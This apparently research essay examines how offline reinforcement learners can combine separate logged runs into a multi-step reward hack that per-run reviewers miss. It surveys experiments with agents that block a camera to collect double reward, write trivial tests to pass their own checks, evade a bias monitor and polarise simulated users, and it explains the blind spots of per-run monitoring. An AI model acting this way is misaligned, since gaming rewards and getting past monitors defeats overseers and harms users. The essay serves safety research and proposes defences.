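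V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The two sides are equal if the intermediate state *w* lies on a shortest route. Each update can combine two segments and roughly double the distance covered, so a 4,000-step route needs about 12 rounds in the ideal case instead of up to 4,000.

Transitive RL achieves this in practice by choosing *w* only from the trajectory that contains both *s* and *g*. Trying arbitrary intermediate states made its results much worse. But Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTRL* that, under this restriction, the learner never gets a target for *s* and *g* if no trajectory leads from *s* to *g*. In the delivery example, no run leads from A to "two parcels delivered", so Transitive RL has no data from which to learn the exploit's value directly. It can be accurate over thousands of steps within a run and still not join separate runs.

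GTRL adds a one-step TD target for goals drawn from the whole dataset. On five tasks that require joining short runs, this raised average success from 9.8% to 35.2%. Some require joining up to eight pieces. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, split each run at its midpoint, then split the halves, and train the short segments before the long ones. Like GTRL, they add a separate bootstrapped objective to connect different runs. Removing either part made their method worse.

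These methods would not necessarily find the delivery exploit. Their one-step or multi-step targets use the next action recorded in the log, and the logged robot stopped after blocking the camera. If the values were exact and stored in a table, both would give blocking no credit.

VAST, described by Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, also works with ordinary rewards. It learns a function G(s, s', k), the expected discounted reward collected between two states that are *k* steps apart. It then looks for the best combination of distance and intermediate state:

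target for V(s) = max over *k* and s' of G(s, s', k) + γᵏV(s')

In the delivery example, moving from A to B takes one step and earns nothing. If the log records "stopped" and "two parcels delivered" as different end states, B is worth 2 and the target for the route through B is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. VAST can therefore join the two runs.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 4 × 4 grid. One logged path starts well but later runs into a penalty, while another has a useful later section. A three-step target counts the penalty against the good first move, so the learner misses the best route, which combines parts of both paths. VAST can use a short segment where the logged path is about to go wrong and a longer one elsewhere.

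Across 30 standard tasks, VAST scored 64 on average, compared with 59 for the next-best method. On 20 harder tasks it scored 12, compared with 7. Its clearest gains were in moving objects and solving puzzles. It was not the best method on either group of maze tasks, so the results do not show that it is better at every kind of stitching.

These methods make value estimates more accurate for whatever reward the system is trained on, which makes long strategies easier to learn, whether useful or harmful. If they help a robot combine parts of earlier attempts to assemble a machine, they can also help it combine them into a long exploit.

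### When the maximum picks the largest mistake

The maximum in the Q-learning target introduces another error. Suppose ten actions are equally good, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be too high by about 0.15 on average. The target for the preceding state includes this error, and taking the maximum there adds more. Over ten such steps without discounting, a worthless strategy could appear to be worth about 1.5, more than the honest delivery.

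Besides favouring exploits that do not work, overestimation can hide a real exploit by making some other action look better.

Actions missing from the log are especially risky. In an example from *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, an operation can run on any of three machines. The log shows rewards of −3 for the first and −5 for the second but has no example of the third. If the network gives the third machine a higher estimate than the other two, the learner will choose it, even though it is the worst.

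Conservative Q-learning (CQL) addresses this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a') − Q(s, a)]

The sum covers all available actions, *a* is the logged action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training to reduce the penalty lowers high estimates for unlogged actions relative to the logged one. The scheduling method also trains two value estimates and uses the lower one in its targets. Neither the penalty nor the lower estimate specifically targets undeserved rewards. If the log contains both blocking and the double delivery, CQL may still leave the exploit with the highest value.

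### Targets that the network cannot represent

A network can also learn the wrong values even when it is able to represent the correct final ones, because bootstrapping produces a series of intermediate targets and the network may be unable to fit some of them. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that the network can represent the targets calculated from any values it can represent.

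For example, suppose a model has a single weight *w* and estimates the values of two states as *w* and 2*w*. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. Neither state ever brings a reward, so the correct values are both zero, which the model can represent with *w* = 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for both states is 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*, but the model cannot give them equal nonzero values. The least-squares fit is a new weight of 1.08*w*. Each round of training therefore increases the error by 8%, and the estimates grow without limit.

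Monte Carlo learning avoids this problem because its targets are observed returns, which do not depend on the model's estimates. A larger network may let a bootstrapping learner fit more of its targets, but the experiments with 591 million parameters suggest that size alone does not solve long tasks.

### Penalising steps with little data

Pessimism is a deliberate way to avoid relying on uncertain estimates. A simple version subtracts c/√n from the value of an action that appears *n* times in the log, where the constant *c* sets how cautious the learner is. With *c* = 0.5, an action logged once loses 0.5 and an action logged 100 times loses 0.05.

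Suppose the delivery log has 100 honest deliveries but still only one setup run and one exploit run. The pessimistic values are:

- honest delivery: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95;
- delivering twice in B: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5;
- blocking the camera in A: 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.85.

The robot delivers honestly because the value of blocking includes both its own penalty and the discounted penalty for the double delivery. If the log contained only one honest delivery, delivering honestly would be worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the robot would choose the exploit.

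The protection disappears quickly as the exploit's steps become more common in the data. With two examples of each step, blocking has a value of 1.13, which is higher than the value of the well-supported honest delivery. Longer setups are harder to support because every step adds a penalty. The table gives the pessimistic value of the first setup action, which must exceed 0.95 for the exploit to be chosen.

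| Examples of each exploit step | 1-step setup | 2-step setup | 4-step setup | 6-step setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.27 | −0.74 | −1.55 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| 25 | 1.61 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.11 | 0.80 |

Without pessimism, the exploit beats the honest delivery for setups of up to six steps. With 100 examples of every step, it still wins for setups of up to four steps.

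### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the reward is completely wrong. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them with one of three false rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They used five algorithms on 15 datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping, and on 15 robot-arm tasks.

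On some hopping and walking data, the two algorithms with provable pessimism generally learned good policies from the false rewards. In a few cases, these policies beat those trained with the true reward. The hopper also stayed upright longer than in the original data, although none of the false rewards encouraged this.

A small grid example, in which the agent should reach a key and avoid lava, shows why. Runs that touched the lava ended early, while runs that reached the key could continue indefinitely. The pessimistic learner gives low values to unfamiliar situations, including whatever might follow once a run is cut off. It therefore chooses longer routes that stay within the data, and these happen to lead to the key. All three false rewards produced the same successful policy.

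Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the reward it receives while staying within the states and actions in the log. Good behaviour also requires a positive data bias, which means that any policy that achieves this must also do well under the true reward. Expert data can meet this condition because copying the expert is the only way to stay within the log. Other data can meet it if bad runs end early.

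The effect weakened when these conditions did not hold. In the HalfCheetah datasets, every run lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. On four of the five, false rewards generally led to policies no better than imitation, though they still gave good results on the expert dataset. On the Hopper and Walker2d datasets collected from many policies, agents trained with false rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true one. The algorithm also mattered, as CQL almost always failed on Walker2d when given a false reward.

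The survival instinct offers little protection against an exploit that the log supports well. The robot can block the camera and deliver twice without leaving the data, so the constraint allows the exploit and the faulty reward favours it. The data are not positively biased for this reward, because a policy can earn the most reward while doing something the designer would reject. Pessimism deals with uncertainty about an action's outcome, and enough examples leave little uncertainty about the outcome of blocking the camera.

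The preference for longer runs could even encourage the exploit, because an honest run ends when the camera records a delivery, while blocking the camera keeps the run going. If the log marked the end of an honest run as an interruption instead of a completed task, a pessimistic learner might avoid honest deliveries for the same reason the grid agent avoided lava. Li and colleagues warn that when a data bias works against the user's intention, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

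They also conclude that broad data coverage can improve the best policy available under a correct reward while making the learner more sensitive to a faulty one. This fits the scheduling results, where random data worked well because the reward measured exactly what the factory was meant to achieve. With a faulty reward, the same variety gives the learner more ways to earn reward without achieving the intended goal.

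## Experiments in which agents learned multi-step exploits

To demonstrate a stitched exploit, an experiment would have to show that the exploit needed at least two steps, that the learner bootstrapped, and that no sampled run already contained the whole strategy. Several agents have learned multi-step exploits, and some of them bootstrapped. In nearly every case, though, the agent collected its own runs, so it could have found the complete exploit by chance and then learned to repeat it.

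### Blocking a camera in a grid world

Farquhar and colleagues built three settings in which a multi-step reward hack earns more reward than the intended behaviour. The one closest to the delivery example is Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera points at the hole, and the run ends when the camera records a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole.

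Each box earns a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. A run without the exploit therefore returns less than 1, while a run with two boxes returns at least 2 − 50 × 0.01 = 1.5, so the exploit returns more whenever the agent has time to finish it.

The main experiments used tabular value iteration, a form of dynamic programming. It starts with values of zero and repeatedly applies the same update to every state:

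V(s) ← the maximum, over all actions, of the expected value of r + V(s')

After M updates, the values include rewards up to M steps ahead, so M is the agent's optimisation horizon. Farquhar and colleagues varied it from 1 to 50. They also rewarded each action for its expected usefulness to the intended task, as part of their proposed training method, MONA. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed a single box into the hole, as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often.

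In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. The horizon limits the length of a profitable setup here, much as discounting does in the delivery example.

The agent used value iteration with a full model of the grid, so it could calculate the result of every action in every state. This is the limiting case of bootstrapping, like learning from a log with perfect coverage and no noise. The experiment confirms that passing values backwards finds the camera exploit under these conditions. Because the agent sampled no runs, the experiment doesn't show that an agent could assemble the exploit from fragments of different runs.

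In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues report training a neural network on the same task with PPO. Over ten trials, ordinary PPO again converged to blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives the final rates from the released data as 91.5% of runs with the exploit and 7.7% with the intended behaviour.

PPO normally bootstraps in part, through its critic, so this experiment is closer to the case of interest. However, the agent trained for about a million steps, or at least 20,000 runs, so it had plenty of chances to sample the complete exploit. The published training curves show average returns, so we can't tell from them whether the agent had begun to block the camera more often before its first double delivery.

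### Tests that are too easy

The other two settings use language-model agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each run has two steps. In Test-driven Development, the agent writes ten tests for a programming problem. Another model scores them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes a program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counts a tenth as much as the program score.

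Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved these problems too well for training to improve it. They trained it with a policy gradient, using ten random seeds.

After 300 to 400 training steps, the agent was writing better programs, but its tests were already becoming narrow. By about 500 steps, it was cheating openly. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it repeated one test and wrote programs that returned a constant. The observed reward rose throughout, while the programs did badly on high-quality held-out tests.

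In the sorting example, leaving out the sorting saves eight characters, which adds only 0.016 to the reward. The agent must take both steps of the exploit to gain from it, because easy tests add little if it then writes a proper program, and a program that returns its input fails a varied set of tests.

Bootstrapping could in principle have helped here, because the prompt for the second step contains only the problem and the tests. A value model could learn from some runs that easy tests lead to high scores and apply this to others. Farquhar and colleagues trained a second model to estimate values, but they don't say whether its targets were bootstrapped. They report that the agents tried the multi-step hack during training. A policy gradient can reinforce such complete runs directly, so stitching isn't needed to explain the result.

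### A hack that became more coordinated

In the Loan Application setting, the agent must decide on loans without using one attribute of the applicant, and a monitor penalises any reference to that attribute. The permitted information gives the rewarded answer in 70% of cases. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that follows the rule can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 and still avoided the monitor's penalties. When the researchers changed only the forbidden attribute, the agent's performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on that attribute.

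Farquhar and colleagues then checked how far the hack relied on coordination between the two steps. They let an untrained copy of the model make the final decision and calculated

(trained agent's reward − reward with the untrained copy) / trained agent's reward

The measure is the fraction of the trained agent's score that is lost when an untrained copy takes the second step, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 gives 0.5. It was low early in training, when the hack worked almost as well with the copy. It later rose to about 0.5 as the agent found a better hack whose two steps had to work together. An agent trained with MONA also reached about 0.5 without using the attribute, so a high value shows only that training the second step matters.

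This order of events made the exploit easier to learn than the one in the delivery example, where the setup earns no reward by itself. In the loan setting, the first step already increased reward given how the model made decisions before training, and the second step could then adapt to it. Complete runs earned more reward at each stage, so the agent didn't need to combine parts of separate runs.

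Sampling a profitable strategy doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it, either. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating and earned higher rewards when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect this happened because of the training set-up, which had longer runs and two agents learning at once.

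### A recommender that polarises its users

Q-learning agents have also exploited faulty rewards, sometimes without any setup. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), one spent almost all its time on a tile that gave a false reward. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), an agent trained on approval mostly gathered apples as intended, but it tampered with its feedback when an available action could corrupt that feedback immediately.

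*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a Q-learning agent whose strategy did include preparation. The agent recommends 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user and earns reward for clicks. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing articles from the opposing side gradually raises the probability that a user clicks on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

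For left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the run testing their preferences. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles for the next quarter and mainly left-wing ones for the remaining half. It did the reverse for right-wing users and followed the preferences of centrists, whom it could not polarise. The strategy also worked on users who had not appeared in training.

A strongly left-wing user in the simulation starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If seeing seven right-wing articles raised the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 75%, the agent would lose about two clicks while showing those seven and gain about five over the next 15 left-wing articles.

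This experiment meets every condition for stitching. The agent bootstraps and takes the maximum. Its state records how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user clicked, but not their order, so runs that recommended the same articles in different orders can reach the same state. A recommender choosing at random would pick the opposing source seven times and then the user's own side 15 times in only about one run in 31 billion, so the agent is unlikely to have sampled this exact sequence early in training.

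But the agent could also have improved gradually from complete runs, because even one extra opposing article makes later clicks slightly more likely. The published plots show only the finished policy, so they don't distinguish gradual improvement from stitching.

The experiment is also a weak example of steps that are all needed for a high return, because a simple policy that chose the first ten articles at random and then kept to the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that Q-learning still settled on polarisation each time they retrained it.

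### Learners meant to be short-sighted

A short-sighted learner, with γ = 0, should have no reason to prepare an exploit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this holds in practice. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
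|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so a short-sighted agent should always defect. Cooperating is harmless here, but it has the same structure as a setup step in an exploit.

Q-learning with γ = 0 nevertheless learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only when the agent started with an artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and the game began as if the agent had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

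Krueger and colleagues attribute the failures to a correlation between past and present actions. While the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional defection earns 0.5, which raises the estimated value of defecting. If the agent then switches to defecting, its previous action is soon a defection too, so each further defection earns −0.5. The estimate for defecting falls, and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the runs that went wrong, the estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close together, even in much longer experiments.

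The result shows that a discount factor of zero may not make an agent short-sighted if its actions affect something it cannot observe. It is not evidence of stitching, because γ was 0 and so the learner did not bootstrap.

Selection among short-sighted learners can also produce long-term behaviour. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Each agent again learned with γ = 0, this time by a policy gradient. Without selection, almost none of the agents cooperated, but with large groups and frequent selection they often did. Selection can favour an agent for rewards that its earlier actions made possible, even when its learning rule doesn't credit those actions for the rewards.

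Rotating the agents between copies of the environment largely removed the effect, because the benefits of each agent's preparation went to another agent. With rotation, no run of the Q-learning test produced mostly cooperative behaviour. Rotation didn't help in a simulated news recommender, where selection had produced more accurate predictions but also faster changes in users' interests.

### Reward hacking by recent language models

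Evidence from 2026 shows that language-model agents exploit long tasks, but it does not identify bootstrapping as the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rates generally rose with the number of linked tasks and jumped at five, the first length that required the agent to produce a result it could not check itself.

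DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but received much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6%. The rest of their post-training also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone that of bootstrapping. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, which has no learned value function, so stitched value estimates probably don't explain its high rate.

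*BenchShield* (2026) reports reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs. Some of these hacks had causally linked steps, in which the agent first gained control of something the evaluation relied on and later used it to influence the result. A long run can contain only a short exploit. In the benchmark from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the median run had 264 commands, only one of which was a hack, although the researchers had inserted the hacks in 128 of the 169 runs.

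*Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on example solutions before starting reinforcement learning. When the hacks were removed from those examples, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later training. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mainly amplified a strategy that the model already produced.

### A direct test

Two searches of research preprints found no experiment in which an agent learned an exploit from logs that never contained it whole. They did not cover forums or news, so such an experiment may exist. The experiments above leave different gaps:

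| Experiment | Did the learner bootstrap? | Could a sampled run contain the whole strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera Dropbox, value iteration | Yes, with a full model | There were no sampled runs |
| Camera Dropbox, PPO | Normally in part | Yes |
| Test-driven Development | Not stated | Yes, the agents tried it |
| Loan Application | Not stated | Yes |
| Political recommender | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Q-learning | No | Yes |

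Camera Dropbox would suit a direct test because its code is public and its states are easy to compare. One policy would block the camera and then never push a box into the hole. Another would start with the camera already blocked and push both boxes in. A third would supply honest runs. A program would confirm that no run included both blocking the camera and pushing both boxes in. The researchers would then train several learners on these runs and test each resulting policy from ordinary starting positions, without further learning.

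A single positive result would not be enough, because plain imitation can also combine two runs. The delivery example shows which comparisons would distinguish between the explanations. The table gives the expected behaviour, starting from A, of tabular learners that store values or action frequencies.

| Log | Q-learning | Monte Carlo | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three runs | Exploit | Honest delivery | Exploit in 25% of runs |
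| The same runs, with a state that records who blocked the camera | Honest delivery | Honest delivery | No exploit |
| The same runs, with no reward for the double delivery | Honest delivery | Honest delivery | Exploit in 25% of runs |
| The original runs plus three complete exploits | Exploit | Exploit | Exploit in 64% of runs |

If the policy stopped using the exploit when the state recorded who blocked the camera, the crossing state was necessary. If it also stopped when the double delivery earned nothing, the policy was responding to a reward from a different run, which would not affect plain imitation. Training on the log with complete exploits tests whether the Monte Carlo learner can learn the strategy at all. In that log, three of the four blocking runs deliver twice, so the Monte Carlo value of blocking is 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35.

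With neural networks, researchers would need to repeat the test with several random seeds and with setups of different lengths. If Q-learning found the exploit after a short setup but missed it after a long one, accumulated value errors would be a likely reason. If a Monte Carlo network found the exploit from separate runs, that would suggest the network had generalised between similar states.

A version for language models could use the test-writing task. Some logged runs would contain easy tests followed by a long, correct program. Others would start from easy tests that someone else had written and contain only the trivial program. Researchers would first have to measure how often the model produces the whole exploit before training on these logs, since it may know the exploit from pretraining. They could then train one copy of the model with bootstrapped targets and another with Monte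 Carlo targets. Using an invented tool with an arbitrary flaw would reduce the risk of prior knowledge, because the model could learn about the flaw only from the logs.

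## What reviewing single trajectories misses, and which changes to training prevent it

Suppose a reviewer reads all three logged delivery runs, looking for a robot that blocks the camera and then delivers twice. No run shows this, so the reviewer approves the log, and Q-learning learns that very strategy from it. The argument that this could happen in real training has four premises:

1. The log contains the setup and the exploit, but only in separate runs.
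2. Reviewers judge each run by itself.
3. The learner bootstraps, and the two runs share a crossing state.
4. The joined strategy works when the agent carries it out.

If all four are true, training can reinforce a strategy that no reviewer saw. The delivery example is designed so that all four are true, but it is less certain that they are true of real systems.

### How realistic the premises are

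The setup and the exploit are most likely to appear only in separate runs when a log pools data from different sources, such as several operators or several versions of an agent. If a single policy with some randomness produced all the runs, some would soon contain the complete exploit. Zhou and colleagues deliberately split behaviour across runs in the logs for their robot-arm tasks, but that behaviour was useful. There seem to be no measurements of how often exploits are split this way in real logs.

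Research on monitoring commonly judges runs one at a time. *Aligning Autoresearch* defines a monitor as something that takes one trajectory, sometimes with the task and the grading program, and returns a judgement about reward hacking. The paper argues that the reward alone cannot reveal hacking, because hacking depends on how the agent obtained the reward. A monitor of this kind cannot detect a stitched exploit before the agent first tries it, because until then no single trajectory contains the whole strategy.

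Reviewers can also compare runs. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested language models on 517 synthetic coding runs, 249 of them harmless. The best model's F1 score, which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, was 45% when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. But each hack in this test was complete within one run, and the models only had to notice that it differed from the other runs in its group. To find a stitched exploit, a reviewer would have to check whether one run reaches a state from which another collects an undeserved reward. A log of 1,000 runs has 499,500 pairs, too many to compare by hand.

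The premise about bootstrapping is well supported for learners that store values in a table. It is weaker for language-model agents, because two runs rarely reach the same state when the state is the full transcript, and because training often uses no bootstrapped values. Methods such as GraphGPO make the premise more plausible for these agents by merging states across runs. The exploit can also arise without bootstrapping, since plain imitation of the three delivery runs produces it a quarter of the time.

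The joined strategy may fail when the agent tries it, as with the box that covers only half the lens. The attempt would still be unwanted behaviour that no reviewer had seen, but it would not count as a reward hack under a definition that requires a high return.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The log divides the setup from the exploit | An assumption; researchers have built such logs for useful tasks |
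| Reviewers judge runs one at a time | The design of monitoring benchmarks; practice inside companies may differ |
| Value passes from one run to another | Mathematics for tables, and experiments on useful tasks |
| The joined strategy works | Experiments on useful tasks; for the camera exploit, a calculation with a full model of the grid |
| Training reinforces an exploit that no run contained | Inference from the steps above |

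### The exploit's reward is in plain view

The best reply to the argument is that the log contains the double delivery, along with its reward of 2. A reviewer who recognises that this reward is undeserved can correct it without knowing how a robot might block the camera. Correcting it also removes the value of blocking, because all of that value came from the reward.

The argument is therefore strongest when the exploit looks legitimate by itself. In the exploit run, a box has already fallen in front of the camera. The robot didn't cause this and delivered two parcels, so a reviewer may attribute the extra reward to a faulty camera and keep the run. The setup run is just as easy to excuse, because the robot put a box in an awkward place and gained nothing from it.

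*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* suggests real settings with a similar structure. One is a network intrusion detector that is scored on avoiding false alarms. Each increase in its alert threshold may be defensible, but together they leave the network unwatched. In a divided log, an operator might raise the threshold after a flood of false alarms in one run, and a system whose threshold is already high might score well on a quiet day in another. Neither run looks like cheating, yet a bootstrapping learner could credit the increase in the first run with the score from the second.

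The usual response to reward hacking is to notice bad behaviour and change the reward function to stop reinforcing it. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching. It works only if the overseer can tell when a trajectory is bad, and if the developers can fix the reward without breaking the agent, replace the agent, and do all this before serious damage occurs. A stitched exploit undermines the first condition, because before the agent first attempts it, the overseer has only two excusable runs to review.

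Reviewers can read the grader's source code as well as the runs. *BenchShield* notes that a transcript shows what the agent attempted, while the source code shows which attempts could affect the score. In the delivery example, the reward program would show that a run ends only when the camera records a delivery. A reviewer could infer that blocking the camera allows a second reward, even if no robot had ever blocked it.

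### What Monte Carlo learning gives the reviewer

A tabular Monte Carlo learner completes the whole exploit in at least one run before its policy starts to prefer the setup, but a reviewer still has to read that run and recognise what happened.

In the earlier online example with a learning rate of 0.1, the policy began to prefer blocking after eight successful exploits. Someone who reads a random 10% of the runs has a 57% chance of reading at least one of those eight, but may not recognise it as an exploit. In *BenchShield*, a language model that was given the task, transcript and outcome of each run, but no record of where the reward came from, missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. A reviewer with that miss rate would have about a 25% chance of catching at least one of the eight exploits, assuming that the misses are independent.

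Some of the errors that Deshpande and colleagues found would be familiar to human reviewers. Models excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or because the agent had openly described its shortcut. They also tended to dismiss hacks as ordinary poor engineering.

### Deleting runs and correcting rewards

The table shows results for several changes to the original three-run log. Every row except the last uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9. Values that the learner never updates stay at zero.

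| Change | Q(A, block) | Behaviour from A | Behaviour if the camera is already blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | Exploit | Delivers twice |
| Delete every run that contains the whole exploit | 1.8 | Exploit | Delivers twice |
| Delete the setup run | 0 | Honest delivery | Delivers twice |
| Delete the exploit run | 0 | Honest delivery | No preference |
| Reduce the double delivery's reward to 1 | 0.9 | Honest delivery | Delivers twice |
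| Reduce the double delivery's reward to 0 | 0 | Honest delivery | No preference |
| Set γ to 0 | 0 | Honest delivery | Delivers twice |

No single run contains the whole exploit, so a filter that deletes runs containing it removes nothing. Such a filter can work very well when whole hacks do appear within single runs. In *Countdown-Code*, the model that first trained on filtered examples reached a true success rate of about 78%, the highest of any safeguard compared. But those hacks were overt and took a single turn.

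A more sensitive detector has the same limitation if it detects only complete hacks. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) scores each response using its gradients, which indicate how training on that response would change the model. An algorithm sorts the responses into two clusters, and an expert examines samples to decide which cluster contains the hacks. This score might flag the double delivery as unusual, but the delivery log contains no complete camera exploit to detect.

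Filtering can also fail for reasons unrelated to stitching. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training GPT-4o only on solutions that did not hack, written by a model whose prompt encouraged hacking. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, probably because the reasoning in those solutions often focused on passing the tests.

Deleting one half of the exploit works only if the reviewer finds every copy. If the reviewer deleted 99 of 100 setup runs from the log, Q-learning would still value blocking at 1.8. A pessimistic learner would value it less, because it lowers the value of steps with a single example. Even if every setup run were deleted, the robot would still deliver twice whenever it found the camera blocked.

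Correcting the reward in B is more thorough. It removes the incentive to block the camera with a box, a sheet or a coat, since all of these setups get their value from the same double delivery. The correction must bring the exploit's reward below about 1.11, or blocking will remain more valuable than an honest delivery. A penalty of 0.5, for example, would leave blocking worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. A reviewer who recognised only the setup as suspicious could penalise blocking itself, but that penalty would have to exceed 0.8.

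Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive to block even if nobody knows about the exploit, because blocking earns no immediate reward. But it also removes the incentive for legitimate preparation. If the robot first had to fetch a parcel from another room, fetching it would have a value of zero. Krueger and colleagues found that γ = 0 may not even make an agent short-sighted if its actions affect something it cannot observe.

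### Testing the policy and looking for joins

Offline training never executes the joined strategy, but developers can do so by testing the trained robot before it goes into use. In the delivery example, one test run from A is enough. The robot blocks the camera and delivers twice, and both steps appear in the same trajectory for the first time.

Test runs need to offer the same opportunities for exploits as the real environment. A simulator whose camera can't be blocked would show only honest deliveries. If the exploit is possible in 1% of starting situations, developers need about 300 random test runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also have to recognise it when it appears. A return above 1 is a clue, because no logged run from A earned more than that.

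The learned values offer a similar clue before any test. Q-learning values blocking at 1.8, but the return that followed it in the log was 0. A program could list the actions with the largest gaps between value and logged return, then trace each value forward to the run that supplied the reward. For blocking, the trace would lead through B to the double delivery, so a reviewer could read one joined strategy instead of half a million pairs of runs. This check is an inference from the arithmetic, and it would also flag useful stitching and simple overestimates. Tracing a value to its source would be much harder in a neural network than in a table.

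### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, keeps the protection of γ = 0 while still allowing honest preparation. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds the discounted value of the next state to the immediate reward, MONA adds an overseer's approval and chooses the action with the highest

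rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human judgements or a hand-written rule. The estimate must not depend on observing what the action leads to.

Suppose the overseer gives fetching a parcel an approval of 0.9 and blocking the camera an approval of 0. The robot learns to fetch parcels because the overseer understands why that helps. Blocking has a total of 0 + 0 = 0, compared with 1 for an honest delivery, and the reward of 2 in the exploit run can't change this. The overseer only has to see no good reason for putting a box in front of the camera, and doesn't have to know that the exploit exists.

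A theorem in the paper describes which parts of the future an agent has an incentive to control. The agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to something in the agent's objective.

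Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is part of the objective. The agent's decision affects these rewards through later states, so it has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, the objective contains only the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control only these two and the state its action immediately affects. When the robot decides whether to block the camera, it therefore has no incentive to bring about the double delivery.

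The theorem does not rule out several dangers. The robot still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look useful to the overseer. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, so if the robot finds the camera already blocked, it can still earn 2 in one step by delivering twice. The robot could also set up a hack by accident. If the overseer gave an approval of 1.1 for clearing boxes out of the aisle, the robot might push one in front of the camera to earn that approval and then take the double reward.

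MONA avoided the multi-step hacks in all three of the paper's settings. With PPO in the camera grid, the released results show a 0% hacking rate and a 99.9% rate of intended behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that always used the exploit. MONA unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. The agent in this test had complete exploits to learn from, so MONA must have worked by changing which steps earned credit. This suggests that MONA would also block a stitched exploit, although none of these experiments trained on a divided log.

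### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can learn a long plan only if each step earns enough immediate reward or approval, so it will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because the experts would not have approved it.

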